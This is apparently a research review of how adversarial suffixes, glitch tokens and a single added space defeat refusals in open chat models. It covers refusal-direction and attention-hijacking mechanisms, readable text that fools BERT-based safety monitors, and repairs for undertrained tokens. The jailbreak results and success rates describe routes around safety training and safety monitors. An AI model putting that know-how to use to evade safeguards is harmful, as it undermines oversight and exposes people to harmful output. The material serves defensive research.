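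Some outputs are harder to classify. When asked for a message that spreads fake news, Vicuna-7B wrote that the moon had landed on the roof of the White House. The model produced fake news as requested, but nobody would believe it.

Gibberish in response to a harmful request gives an attacker nothing useful, so counting it as a failure is a poor measure of danger. The researchers argue that it is still a failure because the model should have refused. That is a reasonable standard for developers, who want a model to behave predictably.

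Phrase lists can also misclassify compliance as refusal. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) uses a list that includes "dangerous", "illegal", "never" and "Hello!". Under the usual rule, a response that gave complete harmful instructions along with a warning that they were dangerous would count as a refusal.

Trained classifiers can have a related weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes how they can rely on refusal phrases instead of the content of the response. The researchers test for this by inserting common refusal phrases into harmful responses and counting how often the classifier changes its verdict to harmless. Such a classifier could wrongly label a response harmless when the model apologizes and then answers anyway.

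These errors matter more for glitch tokens than for ordinary jailbreaks because glitch tokens are more likely to produce strange outputs. A judge that performs well on normal text may do worse on garbled text about a harmful subject. *GlitchPatch* reports 93% agreement between its judge and annotators, but only for all outputs combined. Separate agreement figures for outputs before and after repair would show whether the judge's errors inflated the rate measured before repair.

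### A single space

Tokens that a model knows well, such as a space, can also undo refusals. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* traces this discovery to an error in another experiment, which added a space to the end of Vicuna-7B's chat template, the fixed text that surrounds the user's message and marks where the model's reply begins. Ordinary users normally can't change the template, so the finding is mainly a warning to developers.

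They then tested 100 harmful requests from AdvBench on 14 open models, including nine small ones. Adding the space raised the rate of outputs without a refusal phrase in every small model except Llama 2, although the increase for Llama 3 was only three points.

| Model | No space | Space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
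| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The space also raised the rate for larger models, from 22% to 79% for Mixtral-8x7B and from 0% to 37% for Qwen2-72B. It didn't raise the rates for Claude 3.5 or GPT-3.5, but some other single characters did. All these models are from 2024 or earlier.

The researchers trace the effect to how tokenizers treat spaces. A tokenizer usually merges each space with the word that follows, so a space is a separate token only in certain places and is much rarer as a token than as a character. When the researchers tokenized 10,000 samples of web text with Llama 2's tokenizer, which Vicuna also uses, a number followed the lone space token about 96% of the time.

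A space at the start of a reply therefore makes a number more likely to come next. A number often begins a list, and lists are common in helpful answers. In a collection of chatbot conversations without refusals, about 27% of the replies contained a numbered list. Once the model starts a list, it tends to continue with an answer.

This explanation fits some models better than others. With the space added, Guanaco, Mistral and Vicuna began 82% to 98% of their replies with a number, and none of them did so without it. Llama-7B always began with another space, Falcon with punctuation and ChatGLM mostly with letters. The analysis covers only the first token, so a number may have followed Llama's space. For Falcon and ChatGLM, the added space must have disrupted the refusal in some other way.

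### Rare in the corpus and rare in context

The space result depends on a distinction between two kinds of rarity. If a training corpus has $N$ tokens, the overall frequency of a token $v$ is

$$P(v) = \frac{\text{count}(v)}{N}$$

Its frequency in a particular context $c$, such as the position where a reply begins, is

$$P(v \mid c) = \frac{\text{count}(v \text{ in } c)}{\text{count}(c)}$$

A comma is one of the most common tokens in English text, but almost no reply starts with one. A token that never occurs in training has a frequency of zero, both overall and at any given position.

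The lone space token is less common than the space character, but it precedes so many numbers that a model must see it very often in training. Undertraining is therefore a poor explanation for its effect. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* makes a similar point about glitch tokens, noting that many of the tokens that worked are very common in training data.

The effect of the space also depends on its position, which counts against that explanation. An earlier version of *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* tested the same token, with the same embedding, in different parts of Vicuna-7B's input. The unsafe rate was 3% with no space, and it stayed at 3% when the space was at the beginning of the template, before the user's message or directly after it. It rose to 100% only when the space was at the very end.

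The version of Vicuna in the study is a fine-tuned Llama 2 base model, so the space token was equally common in pretraining for Vicuna and Llama 2's chat model. Their unsafe rates still differed, at 100% for Vicuna and 0% for Llama 2, and this difference must come from later training. Llama 2's chat model produces a lone space as the first token of every reply, so an extra space at the end of the template falls where the model would normally generate one.

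The researchers tested this idea by fine-tuning two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 instructions, with a space token before each training sample for one copy. When a space was added to the template, that copy's unsafe rate was 23%, compared with 99% for the other. Training with the space in a similar position removed most of the effect, but other punctuation marks could still stop the model from refusing.

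Rarity in the corpus might still have some effect. In the earlier version, the researchers also searched for single-character tokens that worked on Vicuna and found 23, most of them from non-Latin scripts and not especially common in training data. They compared these with the characters that most often occur inside larger tokens, which are mainly ordinary letters. The less common characters did somewhat better on models not used in the search, with average rates of 70% versus 58% on Llama-7B, 80% versus 77% on ChatGLM, and 6% versus 1% on Llama 2.

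Some of that advantage could come from the judge, because its phrase list contains only English and Chinese refusals. A model whose reply begins with a Cyrillic letter may continue in Russian, and the judge would then count a Russian refusal as a successful attack.

An inserted glitch token is often both undertrained and out of place in the request, which makes its effects hard to interpret. *GlitchPatch* partly separates the two properties by replacing the glitch token with familiar tokens that spell the same string, which is usually still out of place. After this repair, the unsafe rate fell by about three quarters. It should have stayed high if an unexpected string were enough to undo a refusal.

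## What happens inside the model when a suffix works?

Researchers have several partial explanations of how an adversarial suffix prevents a refusal, and none depends on rare tokens. They describe changes in the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes text. A suffix can weaken the signal that normally leads to a refusal, draw attention away from the request, or push the model into a style of answer that overrides its tendency to refuse. Rare tokens could still be one way of producing these changes, so it matters for each explanation whether common tokens can produce them too.

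### The refusal direction

Every layer of a model adds something to the hidden state, its vector for each position in the text. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the space of these vectors largely controls refusal in open chat models. They found it by averaging the hidden states $a$ at the end of $n$ harmful requests and subtracting the average for $m$ harmless ones:

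$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing this direction from the hidden states stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction to study why some suffixes also work on requests they were not optimized for. For each of two small models, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions. For two larger models, they had one suffix per question. They then tried the suffixes on other questions, with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

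For each pair of question and suffix, they measured two changes. If $a$ is the hidden state at the end of the plain question and $a'$ is the hidden state with the suffix added, the suffix push is

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$$

The orthogonal shift is the size of the change in the hidden state at right angles to $v$. For example, if $v = (1, 0)$ and a suffix moves the hidden state from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the push is 2 and the orthogonal shift is 1.

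The table shows how much the odds of success are multiplied when each measure rises by one standard deviation. (The figures convert the published regression coefficients, with one regression for each measure.)

| Model | Suffixes | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10,000 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 100 | 0.95 | 1.3 |

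Push mattered in every model, though in Vicuna its positive effect was clear only once the regression included the other factors, including how strongly the plain question already activates the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between the old question and the new one predicted success only weakly. All three geometric factors combined still left much unexplained, with a pseudo-$R^2$ between 0.07 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect prediction.

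These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also ran a causal test. They added a term that rewards push to GCG's loss and made new suffixes for Llama 3.2. The best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 pairs, while the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. Rewarding orthogonal shift had a similar effect, raising the number of successes in 2,000 pairs from 29 to at most 53. So rewarding push can help the search find better suffixes, but the gain is small in absolute terms.

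Neither measure depends on which tokens a suffix contains. Either a rare token or a common one could produce a large push, and Ball and colleagues' results are compatible with both because they have no data on token frequency.

How suffixes transfer between models is more informative. In the same study, suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2, and push and orthogonal shift again predicted which ones would work. Angell et al. (2026) found in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. Making models more similar by training one on another's harmless outputs increased transfer. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than requests written in a cipher, which fits their view that ciphers exploit the quirks of individual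 models.

Undertrained tokens are specific to one model and its tokenizer, which is another reason to doubt that they produce most of the effect of suffixes that transfer between models. But Angell et al. compared characters with ciphers, so applying their result to suffixes is an extrapolation.

### Suppressing refusal without getting an answer

If suffixes succeed by pushing the model's activations away from the refusal direction, a search could optimize for that push directly. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tried this on Llama-2-7B-chat in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. They replaced GCG's usual loss, which rewards an agreeable opening, with losses that penalize activity along the refusal direction, either at a single layer and position or across all of them. For comparison, they also removed the direction from the model's activations without a suffix.

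They scored the replies in three ways, by searching for refusal phrases and with two separate judges of harmful content.

| Condition | No refusal phrase | Harmful (Llama Guard) | Harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard GCG suffix | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix aimed at all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
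| Refusal direction removed | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The best suffix works almost as well as removing the direction altogether when success is measured by phrase matching, but the other two measures show that it almost never gets harmful content out of the model. Phrase matching is unreliable here, since it gives plain requests a 39% success rate even though neither judge found anything harmful in those replies.

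The search ran for only 200 steps, which may be too few for Llama 2, and standard GCG did no better. The suffixes may not have weakened the refusal signal enough. They may also have disturbed the rest of the hidden state so much that the model could no longer follow the request, much as when a glitch token makes its output collapse. Removing the refusal direction changes little else, which would explain why it produces so many more harmful answers. The model's replies would show which of these happened.

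Cakar and colleagues conclude that the model's refusal signal is spread over many layers and positions, because the broadest loss did best. An earlier version of the work, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, concluded that suppressing the signal at a single layer and position works better, and that the signal is therefore localized. The table doesn't settle the question, because the broad loss does better by phrase matching and Llama Guard, the narrow one does better by HarmBench, and the differences are small.

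A successful attack doesn't have to eliminate the signal, either. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied where the signal comes from in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, focusing on attention heads, the parts of each layer that copy information from one position to another. From about 10,000 attacks, they kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version, which left 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

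Some attention heads in the early layers respond to harmful requests but become less active when an attack succeeds. Others, in the middle layers, respond even more strongly under attack, and the refusal signal there remains substantial. When Yin and colleagues suppressed just eight of the early heads, without any attack text, the model answered over 95% of the requests it had previously refused. Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to undo most refusals, though they note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

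This seems to conflict with the finding by Ball and colleagues that their most successful suffixes greatly reduced the hidden state's similarity to the refusal direction. But the refusal signal can weaken enough that the model no longer refuses and still be easy to detect. Ball and colleagues also measured the combined hidden state, while the other study measured individual components.

Yin and colleagues traced the silencing of the early heads to the text that the attack adds. They tested GCG suffixes as well as attacks that use readable text, such as long series of example dialogues. If the readable attacks silence the same heads, rare tokens aren't necessary for this effect. The main analysis pools all the attacks, so confirming this would require separate results for each type.

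### How a suffix takes over attention

Ignoring some rescaling, an attention head adds the following to the hidden state at position $i$:

$$\text{Head}(x_i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at an earlier position (or at $i$ itself), $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that determines what the head copies from it, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The weights for each position $i$ add up to 1, so attention to the suffix leaves less for the request. A suffix can therefore gain influence by attracting more attention or by carrying content that has a larger effect when copied.

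The chat template adds tokens after the suffix, and the model starts its reply from the last of these, so the suffix can affect the reply's first token only through them. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this route with two methods. Knockout blocks attention between chosen positions to see whether the attack still works. Patching copies activations from one run into another to see whether the behavior also transfers. The experiments identified the path from the suffix to the final template positions as critical for GCG attacks.

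Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured dominance, which is roughly how much of what attention adds at those positions comes from the suffix. GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance, which they call hijacking. Suffixes that hijacked more strongly also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55, or 0.62 on Qwen2.5. When they suppressed the hijacking, attack success fell by a factor of 2.5 to 10, with little damage to the model's normal performance.

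This is strong evidence that hijacking helps cause the attacks to succeed. Control suffixes made of everyday words in a meaningless order did not hijack the model, so gibberish alone isn't enough. But unlike GCG suffixes, the controls use common tokens and weren't optimized by a search. Random strings of rare tokens would be a useful additional control. If they hijacked the model even slightly, rarity would have some effect of its own; otherwise, the search must be selecting tokens for something else.

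*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) describes the suffix's pull on attention in terms of attention sinks. Wong, Zhang and colleagues define an attention sink, in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, as a token that receives far more attention than its meaning would justify. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the attention has to go somewhere, often to the marker at the start of the text. Tokens in adversarial suffixes are also prone to becoming sinks.

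Amplifying the influence of these sinks increased attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. The 276% must be a relative increase, since a success rate can't exceed 100%, so that attack started with a success rate of at most about 27%. The sinks cause small changes along the refusal direction in successive layers, and these add up until the refusal signal is much weaker. The attention and refusal-direction accounts therefore probably describe different stages of one process.

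Typical attention sinks are the start marker, punctuation and chat-format tokens. These are among the most common tokens a chat model sees, and the start marker may appear in every training example. Punctuation and pieces of the chat format also recur in Geiping and colleagues' attack strings. The glitch tokens in those strings have no obvious connection to sinks.

An undertrained token could still become an attention sink. How much attention a token attracts depends on its hidden state, which starts from its embedding, and training has done little to shape the embedding of an undertrained token. Some of these embeddings might happen to attract a lot of attention, and nothing in GCG's search would exclude them. But rarity would be an advantage only if these tokens attracted more attention than punctuation, which already acts as a sink in many models.

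Attention is only part of the explanation. *AttnGCG* (2024) added a term to the search that directs the model's attention toward the suffix. This raised success rates, but the suffixes transferred poorly to the newest models of the time. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) explains jailbreaks in general through attention. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found an exception when GCG built strings that go before the request. These worked on 35% of requests to Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 40% for ordinary suffixes. But while the model produced the agreeable opening, its attention stayed mainly on the request in most layers, and only the early layers attended more to the added string.

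Eddoubi and colleagues averaged attention weights, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured what attention adds to the hidden state. A token with a low weight can still contribute a lot if the head copies a large vector from it. The exception may therefore be partly due to how attention was measured, but attention weights alone don't explain these attacks.

Moving a string can also change its effect without changing its tokens. When Eddoubi and colleagues tried Llama 2 suffixes on Vicuna, 24% of the attacks succeeded with the string after the request. The figure rose to 73% when they also tried each string before the request and counted a success in either position. Token frequency is the same in both positions, so it can't explain why a string works in only one of them.

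### Suffixes that carry a style of answer

A suffix may also work because it has meaning for the model, even if it looks like gibberish to a person. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested this idea with harmless data. They had Llama 2 rewrite its answers to ordinary questions as poems and as point-by-point lists, and removed anything harmful. For each style, they optimized a suffix that makes a model answer in that style. They then added the suffixes to 520 harmful requests and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the responses.

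Some suffixes were made from tokens and others from free vectors. Free vectors go into the model in place of token embeddings, but the search can set them to any values, so they don't correspond to entries in the vocabulary. The table gives attack success rates.

| Suffix | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 0% | – | 66.8% | – |
| List, tokens | 67.8% | – | 88.3% | – |
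| Poem, free vectors | 3.8% | 5.4% | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| List, free vectors | 99.4% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 98.4% |

The search used no harmful requests, yet the list suffixes undid most refusals in every model. The model seems to commit to a format that appeared mostly in helpful answers during training, as Vicuna does when an added space makes it start a numbered list.

The free vectors never appeared in training, so if unfamiliar input were enough to defeat a refusal, the poem vectors should work about as well as the list vectors. On Llama 2, the poem vectors produced their style in 96% of replies to harmless questions, compared with 98% for the list vectors, but they almost never broke a refusal. The same contrast appears in Llama 3. In the models with stronger safety training, then, unfamiliarity isn't enough, and the content of the suffix makes most of the difference. Mistral and Vicuna are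 too easy to break to show this.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's last hidden state for the full input with its state for the suffix alone. The correlation was 0.73 for GCG suffixes and 0.78 for the list vectors, so the suffix strongly shaped the result. It was 0.54 for the poem vectors, where the request had much more influence. A row of 20 exclamation marks had a correlation of 0.01, so common punctuation doesn't dominate the result just by being present, though it may be a typical sink.

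The same styles can make a model stop refusing even without a suffix. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless answers in list form, it answered 72.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after fine-tuning on poems and 0.5% after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless answers. This fine-tuning involved no unusual tokens, so a model can lose its refusals without them.

Other researchers have looked for recognizable concepts in the activations that GCG suffixes cause. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks activations down into many features, each active only occasionally. Features for harmful content normally activate features for refusal. Adversarial suffixes weaken this link, and a few critical tokens in the suffix account for much of the effect. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examined newer models, including Qwen3-8B, and found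 that GCG suffixes shift the activations toward concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets, even before the model starts its reply. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was toward fulfilling requests written in cipher, which may mean that the model partly treats the gibberish as a coded message. The evidence for these shifts is only observational, and some could be by-products of a successful attack rather than causes of it.

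The clearest case of a readable substitute comes from safety classifiers, smaller models that label text as safe or unsafe. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) studied GCG attacks on four BERT-family classifiers. Patching revealed the same two stages in all four. First, the suffix activates certain neurons in the early layers' MLPs, which process each position separately. Attention then carries the resulting signal from the suffix to the rest of the text.

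Separate attacks on these classifiers activated the same small set of neurons. The researchers worked out what the neurons respond to and used this to write readable text that fooled the classifiers in the same way. The text also fooled NemoGuard safety monitors, which are about ten times larger. Attacks through these neurons therefore don't require rare tokens, although GCG might often use them to activate the neurons. The circuit may not exist in the same form in chat models, because classifiers don't write replies or refuse. Attention in BERT-style models also works in both directions, so it can carry the suffix's signal back to the request, while a chat model can pass the signal only to later positions.

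### Separating rarity from its effects

An experiment to settle the role of rarity would compare suffixes that have the same internal effect but different token frequencies. It would need a chat model with public training data, such as OLMo, and a large set of suffixes. Some would come from an ordinary GCG search and others from searches limited to common tokens or to rare ones. For each suffix, the researchers would measure its push, orthogonal shift, dominance and average token rarity. A judge would score the replies for harmful content.

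They could then pair suffixes with nearly equal internal measurements and different rarity, or fit a regression for the probability of success $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{push} + \beta_2\,\text{shift} + \beta_3\,\text{dominance} + \beta_4\,\text{rarity}$$

If $\beta_4$ is close to zero, rare tokens help only by changing the other three quantities. If it is clearly positive, rarity also helps in some other way. A negative value would suggest that rare tokens damage the answer, for example by making the output incoherent.

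Matching can't show whether rare tokens are unusually good at producing push or dominance, because it holds both fixed. Researchers could test this by swapping single tokens in a working suffix for rarer or more common ones and recording how the internal measurements change. They should choose the replacements at random within each frequency band, because using GCG to choose them would mix the effects of rarity and the search.

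Part of the first comparison may already be possible with the 10,000 suffixes for Llama 3.2 whose push and shift Ball and colleagues have measured. Llama 3.2's training data is secret, but Land and Bartolo's repetition test can find severely undertrained tokens without it. If these tokens are as common in Llama 3.2's vocabulary as in Llama 3 8B's (556 of about 128,000) and each suffix is 20 tokens long, choosing tokens uniformly at random would put at least one undertrained token in about 8% of the suffixes, or more than 800. The actual number could be quite different because GCG usually searches a restricted vocabulary. A few hundred such suffixes would probably be enough to see whether they succeed more often than others with the same push and shift.

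## Does removing or repairing undertrained tokens make a model safer?

Repairing glitch tokens makes a model more reliable and restores many of the refusals that those tokens undo. The effect on adversarial suffixes is much less certain, because the main comparison of repairs tested harmful requests containing glitch tokens but didn't search for new suffixes on the repaired models. Developers can also keep undertrained tokens out of the vocabulary before training or delete them from a finished model.

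### Keeping them out of the vocabulary

Developers can prevent undertrained tokens with little extra work. They have to tokenize the model's training text anyway, so they can count how often each token occurs and rebuild the tokenizer if many tokens rarely appear.

In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) changed BPE itself so that it creates fewer undertrained tokens. They worked on tokenizers for code, where a single project can contain thousands of copies of a name that appears nowhere else. In StarCoder2's vocabulary, they found a long token containing a misspelled "Lorem ipsum" placeholder. The vocabulary also contains the intermediate pieces that BPE merged to build this token, and many of them look undertrained too.

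Instead of joining the most frequent pair of symbols, the best version of the new method joins the pair with the highest value of

$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L$$

where $F$ is the number of times the pair occurs, $R$ is the number of code repositories that contain it and $L$ is the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs 10,000 times in one repository scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A pair that occurs only 1,000 times, but in 100 repositories and five languages, scores about 23,000.

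Chizhov and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter models on code, each with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. They ran Land and Bartolo's repetition test on the 646 tokens in each model that looked least trained. With ordinary BPE, 640 of them were undertrained, compared with 44 under the new ranking. The real reduction may be larger, because nearly every candidate failed under ordinary BPE and there were probably more undertrained tokens beyond the 646. The new tokenizer also compressed unseen code slightly better, so this protection had no obvious downside.

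The remaining tokens were mostly fragments, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN" and "trieve" from "retrieve". The method may also help less with large multilingual vocabularies. In Qwen2.5-Coder, 93% of the tokens that look least trained contain non-Latin characters, compared with 3% in StarCoder2, where variable and function names are the largest group.

Chizhov and colleagues write in their abstract that a good tokenizer provides extra defense against jailbreaks, but they measured compression and undertrained tokens and did not test attacks. Their small code models had no safety training, so there were no refusals for a jailbreak to bypass.

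### Deleting tokens from a finished model

The obvious fix for an existing model is to delete the merge rule that produces each glitch token. The tokenizer then stops one step earlier, and the model receives two smaller pieces that may be better trained. Tang and colleagues tried this on two models, running their repetition, spelling and length tests on every vocabulary entry before and after.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
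|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before deletion | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Share of glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Share of normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Glitch tokens after deletion | 18.91% | 12.74% |

The deletion fixed more than a third of the glitch tokens and still left both models worse off. If $g$ is the glitch rate before, $f$ the share of glitch tokens fixed and $b$ the share of normal tokens broken, the new rate is

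$$g' = g(1-f) + (1-g)\,b$$

For Llama, the share of glitch tokens after the deletion is 0.1717 × 0.6318 + 0.8283 × 0.0973, or about 0.189. The deletion fixed about 37% of the glitch tokens and broke only 9.7% of the normal ones, but the model has nearly five normal tokens for every glitch token, so it fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. To reduce the total number of glitch tokens, it would have had to break fewer than 7.6% of the normal tokens.

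Removing a glitch token's merge rule can damage ordinary words because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In the Qwen model, "rastructure" is a glitch token that people rarely type by itself. The tokenizer mainly uses it to build "Infrastructure", by joining "Inf" to "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", its two halves stay separate and "Inf" can't be joined to them, so "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens. The model then fails at least one of the three tests on the word. The single token for "Infrastructure" still has a well-trained embedding, but the tokenizer can no longer produce that token.

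Deleting more rules doesn't help. Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules for the pieces of each glitch token, and then for the pieces of those pieces. The share of fixed tokens went from 37% to 33% to 38% in Llama and from 41% to 44% to 39% in Qwen. The damage to normal tokens grew at every step in both models.

A more careful method deletes only tokens that aren't used to build longer ones. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, call these tokens leaves. Their algorithm removes the leaf that occurs least often in a sample of text, checks whether either of its two parts has become a leaf, and repeats. In GPT-2's vocabulary, it could remove " TheNitromeFan" and then " TheNitrome". It would keep "rastructure" as long as the vocabulary contained "Infrastructure".

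Deleting only leaf tokens, which no other token is built from, largely solves the problem of stranded tokens. When Purason and colleagues deleted 32,000 tokens from Llama 3's tokenizer by frequency alone and then added 32,000 Estonian ones, the new vocabulary had 2,309 entries that merging could never produce, compared with none when they deleted only leaves. They could remove up to 80,000 of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,000 tokens without a noticeable loss on English and Estonian tasks.

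Purason and colleagues wanted smaller, more efficient models, and they didn't test refusals or attacks. Their method probably removes many undertrained tokens, because large vocabularies contain many of them in languages that a given product doesn't serve. But it ranks tokens by how rare they are in the sample, which can differ from how rare they were in training. It also has to keep the fragments that common words depend on and the single bytes from which BPE builds every other token.

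Deleting a token's merge rule isn't always enough to stop a tokenizer from producing that token. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, looks for a vocabulary entry that matches a whole chunk of text before it tries any merges, so the developer may have to remove the entry as well.

### Four ways to repair a token in place

The other option is to leave the vocabulary alone and change what happens when a known glitch token appears in the input. All four methods below rely on a list of these tokens, so they can't help with any that detection missed.

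**GlitchProber** corrects signals inside the model. (An earlier section described how the same tool detects glitch tokens.) Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, first record how neurons in the later layers respond to a sample of normal tokens. They pick out the neurons that are active for more than 99% of these tokens, and the neurons that are inactive for all of them. When a glitch token comes in, they adjust the activation $a_i$ of each of these neurons:

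$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + \beta \;\;\text{(normally active)} \qquad a_i \leftarrow a_i / \alpha \;\;\text{(normally inactive)}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on how far glitch tokens usually deviate from normal ones. In Llama 2, the method adjusts activity in layers 19 to 28 of 32, because corrections very close to the output made results worse. The adjustment makes the model's activity look more normal but carries no information about which token the user typed. This may be why the method fixes the fewest tokens.

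**GlitchEdit**, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes the token's embedding without any training. The version used for the later comparison mixes the embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbors. It tries different proportions and keeps the original if no mixture passes a behavioral test. If a model uses the same embedding table for input and output, the edit also changes how the model scores that token as a possible next word.

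**GlitchCleaner** adds a small trained component. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, attach it to the MLPs in the later layers, where they found the largest differences between glitch and normal tokens. Each affected weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \lambda AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that together add less than 0.1% to the model's parameters. The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the input contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues train only $A$ and $B$, on prompts that ask the model to repeat glitch tokens, paired with the right answers.

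They keep the rest of the model frozen because training all of it can damage its other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Llama-2-7B-chat on 3,000 such examples, its score on a coding benchmark fell from 12.9% to 0.9%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45% to 23%, about what guessing would give.

**GlitchPatch** changes only the sequence of token numbers that goes into the model. For each glitch token, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text, including combinations that BPE would never produce itself. It ranks them with a quick estimate, tests up to eight of them fully, and scores each on 12 prompts:

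$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_{+}} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

Here $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failures that the replacement turns into passes, $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of passes it turns into failures, $m_{+}$ is the number of prompts the model passed with the original token, and $\Delta$ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model passed four prompts and failed eight. A replacement that fixes seven of the failures and adds two tokens scores about 0.58. If it also breaks one of the four passes, the score falls to about 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. The best candidate must then pass four more prompts before it goes into a table of replacements.

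GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens after the tokenizer has finished, so "Infrastructure" still becomes one token, and GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only when it is a separate token. The choice of replacement sequence also matters. Splitting each glitch token into the two pieces BPE built it from, while leaving all other tokens unchanged, fixed only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in three models, while GlitchPatch fixed 85% to 89%.

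### Results on the same ten models

Tang and colleagues tested all four repairs on ten models, including two sizes of Llama 3.1, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.8-27B. Before any repair, an average of 14.88% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary failed at least one of the three tests. The setup times are for eight A100 GPUs.

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, all models | Glitch rate after | Setup time | Added response time |
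|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 11.37% | 2.2 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 6.30% | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 4.53% | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 2.27% | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

All four do far less damage than deleting merge rules. Even GlitchCleaner broke only 713 of about 1.6 million normal tokens across the ten models, whereas deleting merge rules broke about 10,300 in Llama-3.1-8B alone.

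GlitchPatch's zero follows from its design, since a normal token by itself never triggers a replacement. The repair can still make an answer worse. On four standard benchmarks, GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 questions. Five wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong.

The delay figure for GlitchPatch is based on the assumption that one request in ten contains a token to replace. For those requests alone, the delay was 0.3% to 0.7% in the three models where Tang and colleagues measured it separately. The replacement table fits only one version of a model, so the provider has to rebuild it after any further training.

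GlitchPatch can't repair 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, because they are bytes or other short units that no sequence of normal tokens can replace. Passing the three tests also doesn't guarantee that a model can use a token in practice. On tasks such as answering a question about a name or copying a sentence exactly, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens from 45% to only 68%.

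The developers of the two older methods reported much better results. Zhang and colleagues reported a repair rate of 50% for GlitchProber, about twice the figure in the table, and Fan and colleagues reported 87% for GlitchCleaner, compared with 71% here. Both teams tested mostly older models, and their main figures cover only repetition, but neither difference seems to be enough to explain the gap. Both studies of GlitchCleaner included Llama-3.1-8B, and its repair rate was 95% in one and 68% in the other. When Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that fail the repetition task, the averages were similar to those in the table, at 23% for GlitchProber and 68% for GlitchCleaner.

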